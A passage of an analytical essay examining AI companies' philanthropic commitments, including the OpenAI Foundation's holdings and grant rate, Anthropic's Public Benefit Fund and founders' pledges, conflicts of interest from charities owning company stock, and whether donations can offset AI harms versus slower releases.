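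The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. Giving by one company alone would reduce the risk less. For example, if only the leader gave away 20% of the prize, by the same reasoning the risk would fall from 60% to about 55%.

Even that small effect depends on rivals competing for money, and some AI leaders also worry about who might control AGI. A rival who worried about Anthropic's founders controlling it would not be much reassured by the founders giving away the profits while keeping their votes.

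### The OpenAI Foundation's fortune

*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes figures from the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the company's conversion, which The New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it richer than Harvard or the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned by December.

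That comparison is a little unfair. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million, received its stake only in late October, and can't easily sell shares in a private company. Its grants have since grown. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

Still, $1 billion is only about 0.6% of $167 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply. When the conversion took effect, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers. It set no deadline, and at $1 billion a year the spending would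 take until about 2050.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was committing 5% of its shares to a fund of its own, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with Anthropic's prospectus, the fund received about 847 million shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

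Anthropic's board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone and stays there for most of 120 trading days. The first milestone is $124.50 and the third is about $280. If the board added the maximum each time, the fund would hold roughly 11% of the company at the third milestone, a stake worth more than $500 billion. Anthropic points out that technology companies often give their executives escalating awards of this kind, and says it is directing the shares to the public instead.

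But Anthropic has not yet given the shares away. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, and the board decides who gets the money until it approves a separate governance structure. Anthropic's accountants don't count the shares as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them. The other shareholders will bear the cost only when the fund donates or sells the shares.

Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving, but it also allows more secrecy. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though Token Runner notes that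 the prospectus does not include this promise.

Separately, Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that all seven founders would donate 80% of their wealth. It cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. At the offer price in November, 80% of their shares was worth about $110 billion. Friedman would not have objected to these pledges, because the founders would be giving away their own money, whereas the fund's gifts will come partly from other shareholders' money.

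About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their pledges. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these commitments together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The founders' part is probably 7% or 8%, which would leave about the same amount for the employees' pledges and the match.

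Some of Anthropic's giving also promotes its product. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, a programme that pays fellows to work at nonprofits. At least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. The fellows may do a lot of good, and some of the hosts will probably become paying customers.

These arrangements differ in how much anyone can enforce:

| Arrangement | Who directs the money | What is binding |
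| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit | Investors' contracts set the limits, but OpenAI replaced them |
| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | The whole schedule, if a company signs; it remains a proposal |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation's board | It owns the shares and must use them for its charitable purpose, but chooses when to spend |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board, for now | Anthropic has transferred the shares to its subsidiary; payouts and further shares are at the board's discretion |
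| Founders' 80% | Each founder | Probably little until they hand over the shares |

A charity can sometimes sue over a broken pledge if it relied on the money, but a general promise to give wealth away leaves nobody with an obvious right to sue. Seven people have made such a promise very publicly, however, and would be embarrassed to break it.

### A charity that gains when the company does

The *OpenAI Report Card* traces the Foundation's conflict of interest to the directors it shares with the company. The Foundation would have another conflict even if they shared no directors, because nearly all its money is in OpenAI, so it has more to give away when OpenAI puts profit first.

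Suppose a new product would add $10 billion to OpenAI's value and do $5 billion of harm to strangers. The Foundation's 26% stake would gain $2.6 billion. If directors think a dollar of grants does a dollar's worth of good, they would reject the product because the harm exceeds the benefit. If they think each dollar does three dollars' worth of good, they would expect $7.8 billion of benefit and approve it. Even directors who aren't greedy can make this mistake, because the more good they think their grants do, the more harm they will accept.

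Funding charity from a company's gains isn't always a mistake. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Anthropic's trust chair once helped to run, has estimated that the best programmes save a life for around $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people, though the best programmes could not absorb many billions. Refusing that money to keep the Foundation's motives pure would require a good reason.

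Diversification would reduce the conflict. If the Foundation sold four-fifths of its shares and bought a broad mix of other investments, its stake would fall to about 5%. The product would then bring it only $500 million, and even the directors with the most faith in their grants would see $1.5 billion of benefit against $5 billion of harm. The Foundation would keep control of OpenAI, because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares. But it would be hard to find buyers for more than $100 billion of stock when OpenAI has struggled to raise $20 billion. After a public listing the Foundation could sell gradually, but it would still profit from a tenfold rise in the price through its right to extra shares.

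Separate boards would also help, with one supervising safety and owning nothing, and another holding the shares and making the grants. Anthropic is closer to this than OpenAI, because its trust elects most of the directors but has no claim on profits. However, Anthropic's directors also control the fund for now, and under the fund's milestones they can count a higher share price as a gift to the public. An independent board would make the fund's grants more trustworthy, but it would have no power over which models Anthropic releases.

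### Harms that money can repair, and harms it cannot

Suppose a company's AI puts 500,000 people out of work, and each loses $50,000 a year for two years before finding another job. Replacing their income would cost $50 billion. Anthropic's fund could pay that if it could sell its shares at the offer price, and its legal form would let it pay the workers directly.

Shares in AI companies are rather good insurance against this kind of harm. If AI replaces a great many workers, the companies that make it will probably be worth more, so a fund that owns their shares would have more money when more people need help. A fund that sold all its AI shares would lose this advantage, but one that held shares in many AI companies would keep most of it without favouring any of them. OpenAI suggested a similar fund in an April 2026 policy paper, according to EconoTimes. Its Public Wealth Fund would invest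 in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens.

The workers would still have no right to Anthropic's money. Amodei has suggested that governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). A tax would apply to Anthropic's rivals and later owners as well as its present founders. Foundations can more easily help people in poor countries, who seldom benefit from another country's tax revenue. When the harm is lost income, giving can therefore achieve much of what restraint would, especially if a law or contract fixes the payments in advance.

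This kind of insurance works badly for harms that no payment can undo, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. If the disaster cut Anthropic's share price by 80%, its $70 billion fund would shrink to $14 billion just as the survivors needed it. The money could do more good if the fund spent it beforehand, on vaccines or safety research. EconoTimes reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans some spending on "AI resilience", but a charity that waits for its shares to rise may start too late.

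A defender of speed could reply that donations might save more lives than caution would. If 20% of the $600 million in profit that a company loses from the three-month delay would have gone to charity, the delay costs $120 million in donations, enough to save 24,000 people at $5,000 each. That loss is serious, and it could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a small risk of a limited accident.

The answer changes if the danger is to everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay saves more lives on average than the donations if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 330,000. Nobody can measure a difference that small. But Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of losing control of AI within a year at about 4% when he joined. Losing control might not kill everyone, but if it did, removing a ten-thousandth of that risk would be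 enough for the delay to do more good than the donations.
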